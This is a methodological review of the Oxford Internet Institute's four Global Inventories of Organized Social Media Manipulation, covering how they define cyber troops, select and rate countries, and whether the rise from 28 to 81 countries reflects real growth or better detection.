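# The Oxford Internet Institute's Global Inventories of Organized Social Media Manipulation, 2017 to 2021

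## The four reports and what they count as a cyber troop

The Global Inventory of Organized Social Media Manipulation is a series of four reports on governments and political parties that try to steer public opinion through social media. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department, published the series between July 2017 and January 2021. Each edition lists the countries where the researchers found at least one such government or party actor, and includes tables that compare how these actors organize, what they post, and what staff and money they have.

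The series came out of the Computational Propaganda Project, a research group at the institute under Philip Howard, a professor of internet studies. The European Research Council funded the project from 2015 to 2020 to investigate how algorithms and bots (accounts run by software) affect political debate in Europe. Private foundations, including Ford, Hewlett and Luminate, also funded it. Samantha Bradshaw, a doctoral student and research assistant on the project when the series began, wrote the first three editions with Howard: *Troops, Trolls and Troublemakers* (Bradshaw and Howard, 2017), *Challenging Truth and Trust* (Bradshaw and Howard, 2018) and *The Global Disinformation Order* (Bradshaw and Howard, 2019). Hannah Bailey, a doctoral student studying Chinese state disinformation, joined them for the last, *Industrialized Disinformation* (Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard, 2021).

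| Edition | Title | Published | Country count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | *Troops, Trolls and Troublemakers* | 17 July 2017 | 28 |
| 2018 | *Challenging Truth and Trust* | 20 July 2018 | 48 |
| 2019 | *The Global Disinformation Order* | September 2019 | 70 |
| 2020 | *Industrialized Disinformation* | 13 January 2021 | 81 |

The "2020" inventory covers events up to late 2020 but came out on 13 January 2021, the same day as the University of Oxford's press release, *Social media manipulation by political actors an industrial scale problem* (2021).

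### The definitions

Two terms recur throughout the series. The first is computational propaganda, which Bradshaw and Howard defined in 2018 as "the use of automation, algorithms and big-data analytics to manipulate public life". A network of bots that floods a hashtag is the obvious example, but they extended the term to fake news, clickbait and the illegal harvesting of personal data. In practice, they did not require automation. In 2019 they included Vietnam and Tajikistan, where they noted that officials encourage people to post propaganda from their own real accounts.

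Cyber troops are the people who do this work for a state or a party. In 2017 Bradshaw and Howard defined them as "government, military or political party teams committed to manipulating public opinion over social media". From 2018 onwards the definition is "government or political party actors tasked with manipulating public opinion online". (The 2018 and 2020 editions credit the new wording to the 2017 paper, where the sentence is different.)

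The new phrase "tasked with" is stricter than "committed to", because somebody has to have assigned the task, but "actors" is looser than "teams", because a single candidate can be an actor. Dropping the word "military" made little difference, since the inventory still included army units as government agencies.

Neither version mentions lying, fake accounts or secrecy, so what counts as a cyber troop depends on the meaning of "manipulating". Bradshaw and Howard treated parties and governments differently from the start. In 2017, a party qualified if it purposefully spread fake news or disinformation, or if it trolled or targeted the other side's supporters. Ordinary digital campaigning, such as sending voters advertisements about the party's platform, did not count. They set no such threshold for governments, describing government cyber troops simply as public servants with the task of "influencing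 public opinion", which would also describe a press office. Most of the disputable entries in the inventory result from this difference.

*The Global Organization of Social Media Disinformation Campaigns* (Bradshaw and Howard, 2018), an article in the *Journal of International Affairs*, defines cyber troops more narrowly, as publicly funded government actors who spread disinformation, meaning content that is fake, misleading, fabricated or manipulated. But the article uses data from the 2017 edition, which do not fit this definition very well. According to the article, the typical cyber troop in a democracy belongs to a political party, which need not be publicly funded, and at least one body in the data spread nothing false.

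### What falls outside

In 2017, Bradshaw and Howard distinguished cyber troops, which actively shape opinion, from government hackers, who steal data or break systems. The two can overlap. North Korean operatives have posted propaganda from stolen South Korean accounts, and the 2019 report added hacked and stolen accounts to the list of account types.

The term "foreign influence operation" describes the audience of a campaign rather than its organizer. A cyber troop may target its own country's citizens, foreigners, or both. The inventories list a country because its government or parties manipulate social media, and being the target of someone else's campaign is not supposed to be enough.

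The reports exclude unorganized trolling. When Bradshaw and Howard found suspicious activity in 2017 but no clear sign of an organization behind it, they left the case out and referred interested readers to the project's separate studies of such countries, including one on Canada. For countries that did have an identifiable organizer, the 2017 table of techniques could also include activity that nobody had traced to one. According to a note under the table, it covers automated and trolling activity "even if not clearly associated with a sponsoring organization".

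Readers most easily confuse cyber troops with Facebook's category of "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which covers networks of accounts that work together while misleading people about who runs them. Facebook applies the category to anyone who behaves this way, whereas the Oxford researchers start with who is responsible. In 2019 Bradshaw and Howard excluded Facebook removals in Egypt, Macedonia, Kosovo, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates that had no explicit link to a government or party. The takedown figures in the 2020 edition also cover only networks that Facebook or Twitter had attributed to state actors.

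The authors also left out several kinds of organizer:

- **International bodies.** NATO has a Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence with a list of sponsoring nations, but sponsoring it does not put a country in the inventory. Only national initiatives count.
- **Lone actors, hacker collectives and internet subcultures**, unless they formally coordinate with a government or party.
- **Civil society groups and private firms that act on their own account.** They come in when a state or party hires, recruits or directs them. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that ran social media campaigns for the Kremlin, counts as a contractor. So does a youth movement that works with officials, such as Nashi in Russia or IRELI in Azerbaijan.

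All of these count only if there is a formal tie. Sharing a government's aims or having its silent approval is not enough. Bradshaw and colleagues restated this requirement in the 2020 edition but did not quite follow it, because their example of activity by parties and politicians in Tunisia is a set of Facebook pages "without direct links to candidates".

For Angola, the background notes to that edition, *Country Case Studies* (Bradshaw, Campbell-Smith and colleagues, 2021), include a campaign by the Archimedes Group, an Israeli consultancy whose client nobody has identified. The notes also acknowledge that Angolan politicians and parties have little or nothing to do with most of the manipulation found there. If that is right, most of it is not Angolan cyber troop activity under the inventory's own definition. The remaining evidence is thin and consists mainly of accusations by opposition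 parties that the ruling party had aimed disinformation at them.

### Hard cases

Readers can assess the entries that look odd by asking whether a state or party organizes the activity, whether the organizer stays hidden, and whether the activity deceives anyone.

The Czech Republic entered the list in 2017 because of one interior ministry unit, the Centre Against Terrorism and Hybrid Threats, which had about 20 staff. Bradshaw and Howard recorded no fake accounts or harassment there, and described the Czech comments as fact-checking, neither positive nor negative. The state runs the unit, but the unit neither hides nor deceives, and it is hard to see why its work counts as manipulation. The 2017 report used one symbol, "n", for messages that distract, messages that change the subject, and fact-checking, so the Czech unit has the same mark as Saudi Arabia, where cyber troops flood critical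 hashtags with unrelated tweets. The 2018 report labelled the Czech activity "fact checking" in a separate table of task forces and portals, but kept the country on the list.

Israel is a mixed case. Its government had more than 350 official accounts in Hebrew, Arabic and English, but Bradshaw and Howard described such accounts as clearly marked, and nearly every government would qualify if open, labelled accounts were enough. A stronger reason to include Israel is a programme in which the government worked with student volunteers and gave scholarships to the best performers. Someone reading a student's friendly comment cannot know that the state is behind it, so the state's role is concealed even if the comment is true.

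Britain's entry includes both kinds of activity. The army's 77th Brigade, announced in January 2015, has a mandate for psychological operations on social networks and also keeps a modest Facebook and Twitter presence under its own name. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, it had 153 regular and 123 reserve personnel in 2016, but the Ministry of Defence has not disclosed how many work on online persuasion. Public evidence shows that the brigade meets the first test, but not whether it meets the other two.

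The Joint Threat Research Intelligence Group (JTRIG), a unit of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is much easier to place, because the answer to all three questions is yes. Leaked documents describe Facebook groups and YouTube videos that the unit designed to "discredit, promote distrust, dissuade, deter, delay [and] disrupt", and its staff worked under aliases. In 2019, Bradshaw and Howard counted JTRIG alongside an American case for which all three answers are also yes. The US Agency for International Development had built a text-message social network for Cubans, and its users, more than 40,000 at the peak, never learned who had made it.

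In 2019 Bradshaw and Howard included "politicians amassing fake followers" and named Mitt Romney in the United States, Tony Abbott in Australia and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. Fake followers mislead people about a politician's popularity, but they don't show who organized the deception, because anyone can buy them for anyone, including an opponent who hopes to cause embarrassment. The press reports behind two of these examples are cautious. One headline says fake accounts "may be" driving up Romney's numbers, and the other says Abbott's own party was investigating his. This uncertainty affects Australia's entry in the 2017 report, where Abbott's Coalition was the only organizer listed and inflating follower numbers was the only technique attributed to it.

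The Conservative Party's advertisements in the British election of December 2019 raise the opposite difficulty, since it is clear who placed them. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a finding by First Draft, an organization that tracked online misinformation, that 90% of the party's Facebook advertisements in the first days of that month promoted claims the fact-checkers at Full Fact had labelled misleading. They say their inventory covers this kind of activity. The percentage counts advertisements, not distinct claims, so one disputed figure in hundreds of near-identical advertisements is counted hundreds of times.

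Still, the entry fits the rule for parties fairly well if the party knew the claims were misleading. The party concealed nothing, and many voters would call this ordinary, if discreditable, campaigning. The party's conduct during a televised leaders' debate is a better example of manipulation. Its press office renamed its Twitter account "factcheckUK" while commenting on the debate, passing off the party's view as a neutral check.

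### A category that grew

The scope also changed between editions. In 2019 the heading "government agencies" covered communication or digital ministries and military campaigns. In the 2020 edition, Bradshaw and colleagues also mentioned police forces and said they had begun to count state-funded media, because some states use such outlets to spread computational propaganda at home and abroad. Their example was Belarus, where the government controls more than six hundred news outlets.

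The reasoning is sound for Belarus, but the addition changes what the category means. State broadcasters usually publish under their own names, so the category now includes open propaganda as well as covert units that use false identities. The number of countries with an active government agency is also not strictly comparable with the previous year's.

Bradshaw and colleagues go even further in the case notes for Croatia, where they count "funding websites" as evidence against the government because a ministry had granted about $14,800 of European Union money to Dnevno.hr, a news portal known for disinformation. Such a grant may be reckless, but it is very different from tasking the portal with manipulating opinion, and the notes give no indication that officials told it what to write.

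There are still good reasons for a broad definition. Researchers can often establish that a ministry runs a social media unit, but much less often that its messages are false or that its staff use aliases, because the units that hide best leave the least evidence. An inventory limited to troll farms would also have missed much of what democracies do. In their journal article, Bradshaw and Howard classed 16 of the first 28 countries as democracies, and they had already reported in 2017 that the earliest accounts of governments nudging opinion online came from democracies. After listing JTRIG and the Cuban network in 2019, they wrote that they hoped such examples would prompt a conversation about which uses of these tools are acceptable for a democratic state. That conversation requires a list that includes the contested cases.

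The country count gives very different operations the same weight. In 2017, the Czech Republic added one to the total for twenty civil servants who checked facts, and Russia also added one, for the Internet Research Agency and everything else its government ran. The comparative tables do separate fact-checking from harassment, and a party's advertisements from a military unit, though not always cleanly, as the Czech coding shows.

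## How countries were selected and rated

The inventories draw on published reports of governments and parties manipulating social media, rather than on posts the team collected or accounts it traced. The team coded these reports in a spreadsheet and asked people who knew the countries to check the results. A country's inclusion therefore depends on whether somebody had already exposed a cyber troop there, in a source and a language the team could reach.

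### From keyword to country

Each edition began with searches in LexisNexis, a commercial archive of news articles, and in Google, Yahoo and Bing. The team combined keywords such as "bot", "troll", "psyops" (psychological operations) and "sock puppet" (an invented online persona). This is purposive sampling, in which researchers pick cases because they show the thing under study. It works well for learning what forms manipulation takes, but it cannot show what share of the world's governments engage in it, because the team looked only for positive cases and none of the four editions lists the countries where it searched and found nothing.

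The search keywords changed from year to year. In 2017 Bradshaw and Howard searched for "astroturf" (fake grassroots support) and "persona management". In 2018 they added "disinformation", "misinformation" and "Cambridge Analytica", the name of a political consultancy. Instagram, WhatsApp and YouTube were added in 2019. In 2020 all the platform names were dropped and "fake news" was added. The published keywords are all in English, even for editions where the team read material in other languages.

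The researchers then gave each article a credibility score from one to three, based on its outlet, and discarded the lowest category, which held content farms and personal or hyper-partisan blogs. (Three was the best score in 2017 and the worst from 2018 onwards.) Major news organizations made up the top category, with smaller outlets and expert blogs in the middle. Scoring by outlet made this a coarse filter. In 2017 the British tabloid *The Mirror* ranked alongside Reuters, and the middle category included Medium, where anyone can publish. The 2017 bibliography also includes a post from Daily Kos, a partisan American blog, about one of the American contractors in the inventory. It presumably came in at a later stage, for which the authors mention no scoring.

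The coders used the remaining articles to fill in a spreadsheet with fields for each team's size, place within government, tools, training and money. They then consulted reports by think tanks, universities, government agencies and civil society groups, which added detail and sometimes new countries. From 2018, research assistants also wrote a short profile or case study of each country and sent it to outside experts, who corrected facts, suggested further sources and commented on how reliable the data were.

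### The arithmetic of the first list

Only the 2017 edition gives figures for the search. Bradshaw and Howard found 104 news stories and kept 83. These established cases in 23 countries, an average of fewer than four stories per country. The specialist reports added two more countries, for a total of 25, but the paper lists 28.

*Troops, Trolls and Troublemakers*, the 2017 inventory, says in its introduction that it examined 25 countries, but names 28 in the next paragraph. It does not explain the difference. The other three should not have come from the experts, since the report describes consulting them as a way to double-check news reports, not to add information. Most likely, three countries were added late and nobody updated the text.

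The bibliography fits that explanation but does not identify the three countries. It contains articles from June and July 2017, weeks before publication, and items in German, Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, although the paper describes its news and think tank sources as English only. The total may also have been unsettled outside the paper, because the Malaysian newspaper The Star (2017) reported 29 countries the day after publication.

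A smaller problem is that the 2017 table of techniques also covers activity with no known organizer, so a reader cannot tell which entries belong to a cyber troop. Poland is the clearest case, because its entries for parties and private contractors contain only the words "Evidence Found", while every other party and contractor in the 2017 inventory is named.

### Languages and reviewers

The team's reach grew after 2017, but not steadily.

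| Edition | Languages the team read | Countries covered in English only | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | English, by the authors' account | All 28 | Where the authors thought it necessary |
| 2018 | Ten, of which eight are named | 14 of 48 | 34 of 48 countries |
| 2019 | Twelve | 21 of 70 | Case studies, which existed for 84% of countries |
| 2020 | Eight | 35 of 81 | Case studies, number of countries not given |

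The 2018 edition improved on the 2017 one. BBC Monitoring, the part of the BBC that follows and translates foreign media, supplied articles from Malaysia, Kyrgyzstan and Taiwan, and Bradshaw and Howard named the 34 countries for which they had consulted experts. Comparing their two lists shows that the evidence was thinnest for Armenia, Cambodia, the Czech Republic, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, for which the team relied on English-language reporting and had no expert to check it.

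In 2020 the team could read Dutch and Hebrew, which it had lacked before, but lost Greek, Hungarian, Italian, Persian, Polish and Portuguese. The researchers had studied Brazil in Portuguese for two editions but went back to using only English. BBC Monitoring translated articles for eight countries that year, six of them new to the inventory, which matters when comparing editions. The lists also contain small errors. In 2019 Bradshaw and Howard listed Hungarian among the languages they read but Hungary among the countries they covered only in English. Bradshaw and colleagues did the same with Russia and Syria in 2020, despite listing Russian and Arabic.

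The main strength of this method is that outsiders can check each entry against the articles behind it. In 2017 the authors used what experts told them only if they could verify it in print. From 2019 they put their sources in a public Zotero library (an online bibliography), which had tags for each country by 2020.

Press bias is harder to deal with. The researchers acknowledged it and used several search engines to reduce it, which helps if one engine misses local outlets but not if no journalist has written the story. A country with investigative reporters, or one that foreign correspondents watch closely, will produce more evidence than a country with neither. The researchers accepted that there were "almost certainly" operations that nobody had documented. Evidence can also be overcounted, since several outlets repeating one accusation may look like independent sources.

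### Costa Rica: the evidence behind one entry

Costa Rica joined the inventory in the 2020 edition. The political scientist Simone Bunse set out the evidence in *Global Cyber Troops Country Profile* (2021), drawing on news coverage, four anonymous interviewees and comments from two expert reviewers.

The best evidence comes from the 2018 presidential runoff. The campaign of Fabricio Alvarado, the candidate of the evangelical National Restoration Party, commissioned six unrepresentative polls that put him 10 to 15 points ahead. The party shared them widely on Facebook as if they were independent. This became known because the party refused to pay the pollster's $31,200 invoice, and the pollster went to the electoral tribunal.

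Other incidents fit less well. The same party illegally obtained private data on 2.5 million voters and sent 6.4 million text messages in eleven days. These were campaign advertisements, and text messages are not social media, although they directed people to the Facebook page where Alvarado had posted the polls. In 2019, leaders of a breakaway party shared a false story that the government was about to raise value-added tax from 13% to 16%. The story came from a website owned by the party president's communications firm, and followers passed it on about 1,100 times.

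The polls alone probably justify the entry, since a party organized the deception and hid its role. But Bunse listed no government agency, found very little automation, and described the activities of politicians as "mostly uncoordinated", which fits poorly in an inventory of organized manipulation. The profile also covers a trade union leader and a network of anti-immigrant Facebook pages. Neither should count under the inventory's rules, because the profile doesn't show that a party directed them.

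Some detail could also get lost between a profile and the comparative tables. Bunse marked "Citizens & Influencers" as present in Costa Rica, but wrote that parties had not made systematic use of influencers. Bradshaw and colleagues reported that 51 countries "worked with influencers". If they took that total from the same column, they may have counted Costa Rica because of individual activists.

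The Costa Rica profile, a journal article and a news report all present the same study. *Las tropas cibernéticas y la manipulación política en línea en Costa Rica* (Bunse, 2021) gives much the same account as the profile. It appeared in *Logos*, a journal of LEAD University, where Bunse is a senior fellow. A footnote explains that the Oxford Internet Institute had published an earlier version as part of the Global Inventory, so the article is a revision and not independent confirmation. It does make some points clearer. The entry for government agencies, blank in the profile, now states that Bunse found no evidence. The article also dates the first report to 2014 but adds that the activity became much more common from the 2018 campaign onwards. The news site Q Costa Rica covered the findings as research published by Oxford.

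Costa Rica is better documented than most entries because the project published its 2020 case study separately, which it did for only one other country, Belarus. Bunse rated Costa Rica's capacity as low compared with other Latin American countries, and named Brazil, Mexico and Colombia as having more sophisticated operations. However, the main report also rates Colombia's capacity as low.

### The capacity rating

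In 2017, a country's capacity score was the number of types of organization involved, out of five: government, parties, civil society groups, citizens and private contractors. The score measured variety rather than strength. Bradshaw and Howard estimated that China had two million people promoting the party line and gave it a two, while the Philippines, with 400 to 500 people, got a four. Britain, with 1,500 staff, and the Czech Republic, with 20, both got a one.

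The 2018 edition replaced the count with four levels of capacity. Minimal-capacity teams were new, or had been active earlier and might have stopped. Low-capacity teams were active around elections and used only a few techniques. Medium-capacity teams had full-time staff all year round, and high-capacity teams also had many people and large budgets. The 2020 edition dropped the minimal level.

The 2019 and 2020 inventories list five factors in a country's rating: the number of government actors, the sophistication of the tools, the number of campaigns, the size and permanence of the teams, and the money spent. The Institute published no weights or thresholds, so a reader cannot work out how large a budget has to be for a given rating, or whether a big staff makes up for crude tools.

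| Country | 2017 (types of organization) | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1 | Low | Minimal | Medium |
| India | 2 | Low | Medium | High |
| Australia | 1 | Low | Minimal | High in the text, medium in the table |
| South Korea | 1 | Minimal | Minimal | Medium |
| Czech Republic | 1 | Minimal | Low | Medium |

India's rise could be genuine, but it may partly reflect better information about operations that already existed. The 2018 inventory had no figures for team size or spending there, while the 2019 inventory listed teams of 50 to 300 people and more than $1.4 million in contracts and advertising.

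Taiwan's rating is harder to explain. In 2019 Bradshaw and Howard marked its cyber troops as "No Longer Active", but a year later Bradshaw and colleagues rated its capacity as medium. Activity can revive around an election, but medium capacity is supposed to mean permanent staff, and they described the Taiwanese teams as temporary. South Korea also went from "No Longer Active" to medium, but with permanent teams.

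Australia has two conflicting ratings in 2020. The table also describes its teams as temporary, which fits neither rating. The mismatch is common, since 18 of the 37 countries in the medium table have temporary teams. Low-capacity teams are supposed to stop between elections, but Serbia and Uzbekistan have permanent teams and a low rating. The 2018 edition gives a low rating to Tanzania, which is not among its 48 countries.

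The 2019 and 2020 reports both fairly describe the rating as a "simplistic measure". It can distinguish China from Costa Rica, but it cannot show that a particular country moved up or down a level, because an apparent change may come from differences in the evidence, the definitions or the person doing the rating.

The researchers could have tested whether their assistants applied the same standards by having two people code the same material separately and reporting how often they agreed, as content analysts commonly do. None of the four method sections reports such a test, though five research assistants collected the preliminary data and drafted the profiles in 2018, and four did so for the much longer list in 2020. The omission is tolerable for a simple question, such as whether a party hired a particular firm, because readers can check the source, but rating a country's capacity depends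 much more on judgement. Expert review does not replace the test, because someone who checks the facts in one country's profile cannot tell whether another assistant applied the same standard to the next.

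## What the reports found and what the rise from 28 to 81 countries shows

For most of the findings in the inventories, the team recorded whether it had found something in each country, such as bots or a hired firm, and then counted the countries where it had. The table gives the main totals from the last three editions, each as a share of the countries listed that year.

| Countries where the team found | 2018 (of 48) | 2019 (of 70) | 2020 (of 81) |
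|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 38 (79%) | 50 (71%) | 57 (70%) |
| Human-run accounts | 33 (69%) | 60 (86%) | 79 (98%) |
| State-sponsored trolling | 27 (56%) | 47 (67%) | 59 (73%) |
| Government agencies at work | no total | 44 (63%) | 62 (77%) |
| Parties or politicians at work | 30 (63%) | 45 (64%) | 61 (75%) |
| Private firms at work | 21 (44%) | 25 (36%) | 48 (59%) |

Bots turned up in more countries each year, but the share of countries with them fell from 79% to 70% because many of the newly added countries had no recorded bots. The fall is not evidence that governments were giving bots up, since the account tables for 2019 and 2020 cover everything found since 2010, and a country that stopped using bots would still be counted. The share had risen earlier, from 61% in 2017, when Bradshaw and Howard marked automated accounts in 17 of 28 countries. The 2019 figure is uncertain, because Bradshaw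 and Howard wrote 50 of 70 in the text, which is 71%, but printed 80% in the graphic.

Part of the rise in human-run accounts comes from a change in categories. In 2018 and 2019 the team had a separate category for cyborg accounts, which mix software with human control. In 2020 Bradshaw and colleagues dropped that category and counted "human-curated" accounts, which may be real or fake and may use some automation.

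The totals also grew faster than the list of countries. The number of countries with human-run accounts rose by 19 between 2019 and 2020, while the list grew by only 11, so at least eight of the gains were in countries already listed. The number with disinformation and manipulated media rose from 52 to 76, so at least 13 of those gains were in countries already listed. Because the table accumulates a decade of evidence, it doesn't show whether cyber troops in those countries took up new methods or researchers learned about old ones.

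### What each edition stressed

The main theme in 2017 was the difference between regimes. Bradshaw and Howard reported that every authoritarian government on the list aimed campaigns at its own population and that only a few also targeted foreigners. They wrote that almost every democracy had campaigns aimed at foreign publics, while party campaigns targeted voters at home. These findings are hard to reconcile with their journal article on the same data, in which they named domestic audiences as the most common target in both democracies and authoritarian states and found foreign targets in "only a few instances".

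The article also ranks democracies highest for capacity, which it measures by the average number of tools. The averages were 4.63 for 16 democracies and 4.4 for 10 authoritarian states. That difference is too small to support a ranking, because a single missed news story could change a country's count by one tool.

The 2018 edition turned to elections and private messaging. Bradshaw and Howard found political parties using computational propaganda during elections or referendums in 30 of 48 countries, and campaigns on chat applications in about a fifth of the countries, mostly in the Global South. Their table marks 12 countries for "chat apps and other platforms", but the entries for Israel and Britain are Instagram and Tinder. The other ten include WhatsApp in Brazil, India and Kenya, and Telegram in Iran.

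A year later Bradshaw and Howard reported organized campaigns on Facebook in 56 of 70 countries, more than on any other platform. They also counted 26 authoritarian states that used computational propaganda to suppress rights, discredit opponents or drown out dissent. Facebook and Twitter had traced campaigns aimed at foreign audiences to seven states, namely Russia, China, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Venezuela, India and Pakistan. China had mostly kept its campaigns on domestic platforms until the Hong Kong protests of 2019, when it began using Facebook, Twitter and YouTube aggressively.

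The figure of seven counts only what two companies chose to disclose, and Bradshaw and Howard accepted that it did not capture the full extent of foreign operations. The same problem affects the ranking of platforms. In *Trends in Online Influence Efforts*, a Princeton-based study of covert state campaigns, Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt (2020) also found Facebook and Twitter far ahead of other platforms, but warned that this might reflect how much those two companies disclose.

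### Firms, money and removed accounts

Private firms were the main theme of the last edition. The team had found them at work in 9 countries in 2017, 21 in 2018 and 25 in 2019, and then in 48 in 2020. This is the sharpest rise in the series, since the number nearly doubled while the list grew by 16%. Bradshaw and colleagues counted more than 65 firms selling such services since 2018. One was Estraterra, a Canadian-based firm that worked for political consultants in Ecuador and spent about $1.38 million on Facebook advertisements there and elsewhere in Latin America. (On the project's web page, Bradshaw and colleagues call the 48 "instances" of private companies, but the report counts countries.)

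Some of the rise must come from the discovery of firms that were already operating. At least 12 of the 23 added countries were already on the inventory's list, and Bradshaw and colleagues credit takedowns and journalists with helping to identify the firms. The Princeton data are mixed. Martin and colleagues also saw a recent turn to marketing firms, but the share of domestic campaigns in their data that involved companies had fallen.

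The spending totals are not directly comparable across editions because they measure different things. In 2018 Bradshaw and Howard put spending since 2010 at more than half a billion dollars, while the headline figure in the 2020 edition was almost $60 million since 2009. The difference reflects what was counted, not a collapse in spending. The 2018 total included research and development and some counter-extremism work, and four entries in its table add up to more than half a billion dollars: American programmes of $50 million, $200 million and $202 million, and $100 million in Israel. The 2020 figure covers only contracts with private firms. It must also leave out the Israeli $100 million, which still appeared in the 2019 table.

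Bradshaw and colleagues give two conflicting versions of the $60 million. In most places they write "almost" $60 million since 2009, but in the chapter on budgets they write that governments signed "more than" $60 million in contracts between January 2019 and November 2020. The period since 2009 appears three times and is probably the intended one. They say they counted only confirmed reports and suspect that the real amount is much higher.

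Over the same 23 months, Facebook and Twitter removed more than 317,000 accounts and pages that they attributed to state actors. Twitter accounts made up 294,096 of these, or about 93%. The rest were 10,893 Facebook accounts and 12,588 Facebook pages. The total excludes 603 Facebook groups and 1,556 Instagram accounts. These counts are a poor measure of the two platforms' relative importance, because an automated Twitter account with no followers counts as much as a Facebook page with a large audience. Cyber troops had spent about $10 million on Facebook advertising.

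### The argument that manipulation spread

The country count rose from 28 to 81 in three and a half years. To read this as the spread of manipulation itself, one has to assume the following:

1. Every country on a list had active cyber troops when the list came out.
2. The team compiled all four lists in the same way.
3. A country missing from an earlier list had no cyber troops at that time.

Countries stayed on the list even if their cyber troops were no longer active. Bradshaw and Howard described the teams in Argentina and South Korea as "Previously Active" in 2018, and marked Ecuador, South Korea and Taiwan "No Longer Active" in 2019. No country ever left the list, so the total is the number of countries where the researchers had ever found a cyber troop, and it could only stay level or rise. It would have risen even in a year when half the world's cyber troops disbanded, provided that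 the researchers found one new case.

Nor did the team compile the lists alike, since it changed its languages and search terms and added state-funded media in 2020.

The assumption about missing countries matters most, because the whole increase consists of countries that were missing before. Bradshaw and Howard acknowledged in their article that data were "spotty at best", and that they had consulted experts only after identifying a case. Experts could therefore correct the entry for a listed country, such as Brazil, but nobody asked them whether an unlisted country, such as Malaysia, belonged on the first list.

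Even an incomplete list would grow in step with the real number of countries if the team missed the same proportion of cases every year. In 2019, Bradshaw and Howard gave reasons to doubt that it did. They wrote that journalists, academics and activists had better tools and a more precise vocabulary for finding such campaigns, and that the team had refined its own search terms. They also found that many countries had shown elements of organized manipulation for a decade. However, a graphic on the same page gives the increase in countries "using" such campaigns over two years as 150%.

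Bradshaw and colleagues do not repeat the point about better detection in the 2020 edition. They do say that the growth is in publicly identified cases, but their first key finding is that activity "continues to increase around the world". On the Institute's page for the report, they also say the increase in state-backed activity "has yet to stall".

### Dating the new entries

Bradshaw and Howard's 2018 inventory includes a column headed "Year of First Report", which can be used to test how much of the first jump was new. The 20 countries added to the list that year divide as follows.

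| Year of first report | Countries added in 2018 |
|---|---|
| 2005 to 2012 | Austria (2005), Nigeria (2007), Malaysia (2008), Hungary (2010), United Arab Emirates (2012) |
| 2013 to 2016 | Kenya (2013), Kyrgyzstan (2015), Cambodia, Colombia, Egypt, Italy, Myanmar and South Africa (all 2016) |
| 2017 to 2018 | Angola, Armenia, Cuba, Netherlands, Pakistan and Thailand (all 2017), Zimbabwe (2018) |

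Of the 20 countries added in 2018, 13 had reports from 2016 or earlier, before the first inventory came out. Of all 48 countries, 40 had reports that early. The Czech Republic's first report dates from 2017, but it was already on the first list, so a complete 2017 edition would have had at least 41 countries. On that basis, the increase to 48 was at most 17%, compared with 71% from the published totals.

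The dates are imperfect. Austria's is a year before Twitter launched, so it is unclear what sort of social media campaign the report could have described. The year of a report may also differ from the year when a team started work. Where the 2018 edition corrected a year from the 2017 one, however, it always gave an earlier one. It did so for five of the original 28 countries (Israel, Mexico, Serbia, Ukraine and the United States). Bradshaw and Howard had written in 2017 that the earliest reports emerged in 2010, but their 2018 table had five countries with reports before that.

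Some of the growth may still have been real. In 2018 Bradshaw and Howard attributed much of the increase to parties spreading disinformation during elections and to governments that felt threatened by foreign interference and built their own operations. In 2019 they again said that some entrants were new and experimenting. Their 2018 table describes the teams in eight of the 20 added countries as "Newly Formed". Two of these, Kenya and Italy, had reports from 2013 and 2016, which leaves six whose dates fit the description: Angola, Armenia, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Thailand and Zimbabwe. Six new entrants in a year would be a real increase, but less than a third of the published increase.

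The same column suggests an earlier spread. Of the 48 countries, 8 had a first report by 2010, 24 by 2013 and 40 by 2016. Press attention probably grew over those years too, so these dates are weak evidence about the number of cyber troops. If they are roughly right, most of the spread happened before Oxford began counting.

The later editions have no such column, so nobody can repeat the exercise from their tables for the 22 countries added in 2019 or the 11 added in 2020. For Costa Rica, which was added in 2020, Bunse's article in *Logos* gives 2014 as the year of the first report. Tajikistan looks more like a true newcomer, because it was added in 2019 and Martin and colleagues date the start of its domestic campaign to the same year.

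### Other ways of measuring

A fixed set of countries would avoid part of the problem. Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights, scores about 65 countries each year in its *Freedom on the Net* reports. Its analysts consider online manipulation among other things, and a country's score can improve as well as worsen. *Measuring online political activity* introduced the Digital Society Project, which uses the expert survey of V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that measures democracy. The survey asks country specialists how often a government spreads false information on social media, so it gives a level for each year, while the inventory records a yes or a no. Publicity can still affect both approaches, because analysts and specialists read the news, and a well-known report on disinformation may influence their judgments.

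The Princeton dataset uses evidence closer to the inventory's and is more useful for testing the trend. Martin and colleagues counted campaigns, defining each by its attacker, target and political goal. To be included, a campaign needed a state or ruling party behind it, content that looked as if ordinary local people had produced it, and documentation from at least three sources. They found 76 foreign campaigns, 64% of them by Russia, and 20 domestic campaigns run by 18 countries.

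Much of the gap between 18 countries and 81 comes from different rules about what to count. In *Political Influence Through Social Media Is Growing, But Slowly*, Shapiro, Martin and Ilhardt (2020) explained that they had left out party campaigns in some democracies because such parties do not necessarily represent the state. They gave the example of India, where the governing party and the opposition Congress had both long used influence operations that the Oxford team would count.

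Martin and colleagues also recorded when each campaign began. The number of new campaigns peaked in 2017, when 18 foreign and 6 domestic campaigns started. Only three new foreign campaigns began in 2019, all of them Russian.

Their dataset grew in the same way as the inventory. The first version, from July 2019, had 53 foreign campaigns, and the August 2020 update had 76, an increase of 43%. Of the 23 additions, 20 had begun before 2019. The researchers had previously missed these 20 or lacked evidence for them, and 12 were identified from information that came out after late June 2019, much of it from Facebook's removals. Comparing only the two totals would therefore suggest a surge in a period when, by the researchers' own dating, few campaigns were starting. The low figure for 2019 is also tentative, since later disclosures could raise it.

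The two projects are not independent checks on each other. Martin and colleagues describe the Oxford method as similar to theirs, and they took their list of major news outlets from the 2017 inventory, adding Politico. They also went through all the working papers of Howard's project. Yet the two teams drew different conclusions from similar material. Bradshaw and Howard called computational propaganda "ubiquitous and pervasive" in 2019, while Shapiro and colleagues wrote a year later that state-backed influence efforts were becoming more widespread but "not yet pervasive".

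*Introducing the Online Political Influence Efforts dataset* (2023), the version in the *Journal of Peace Research*, covers 78 foreign and 25 domestic campaigns, with data up to early 2021. That is two more foreign and five more domestic campaigns than in August 2020.

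## How the press and politicians used the reports

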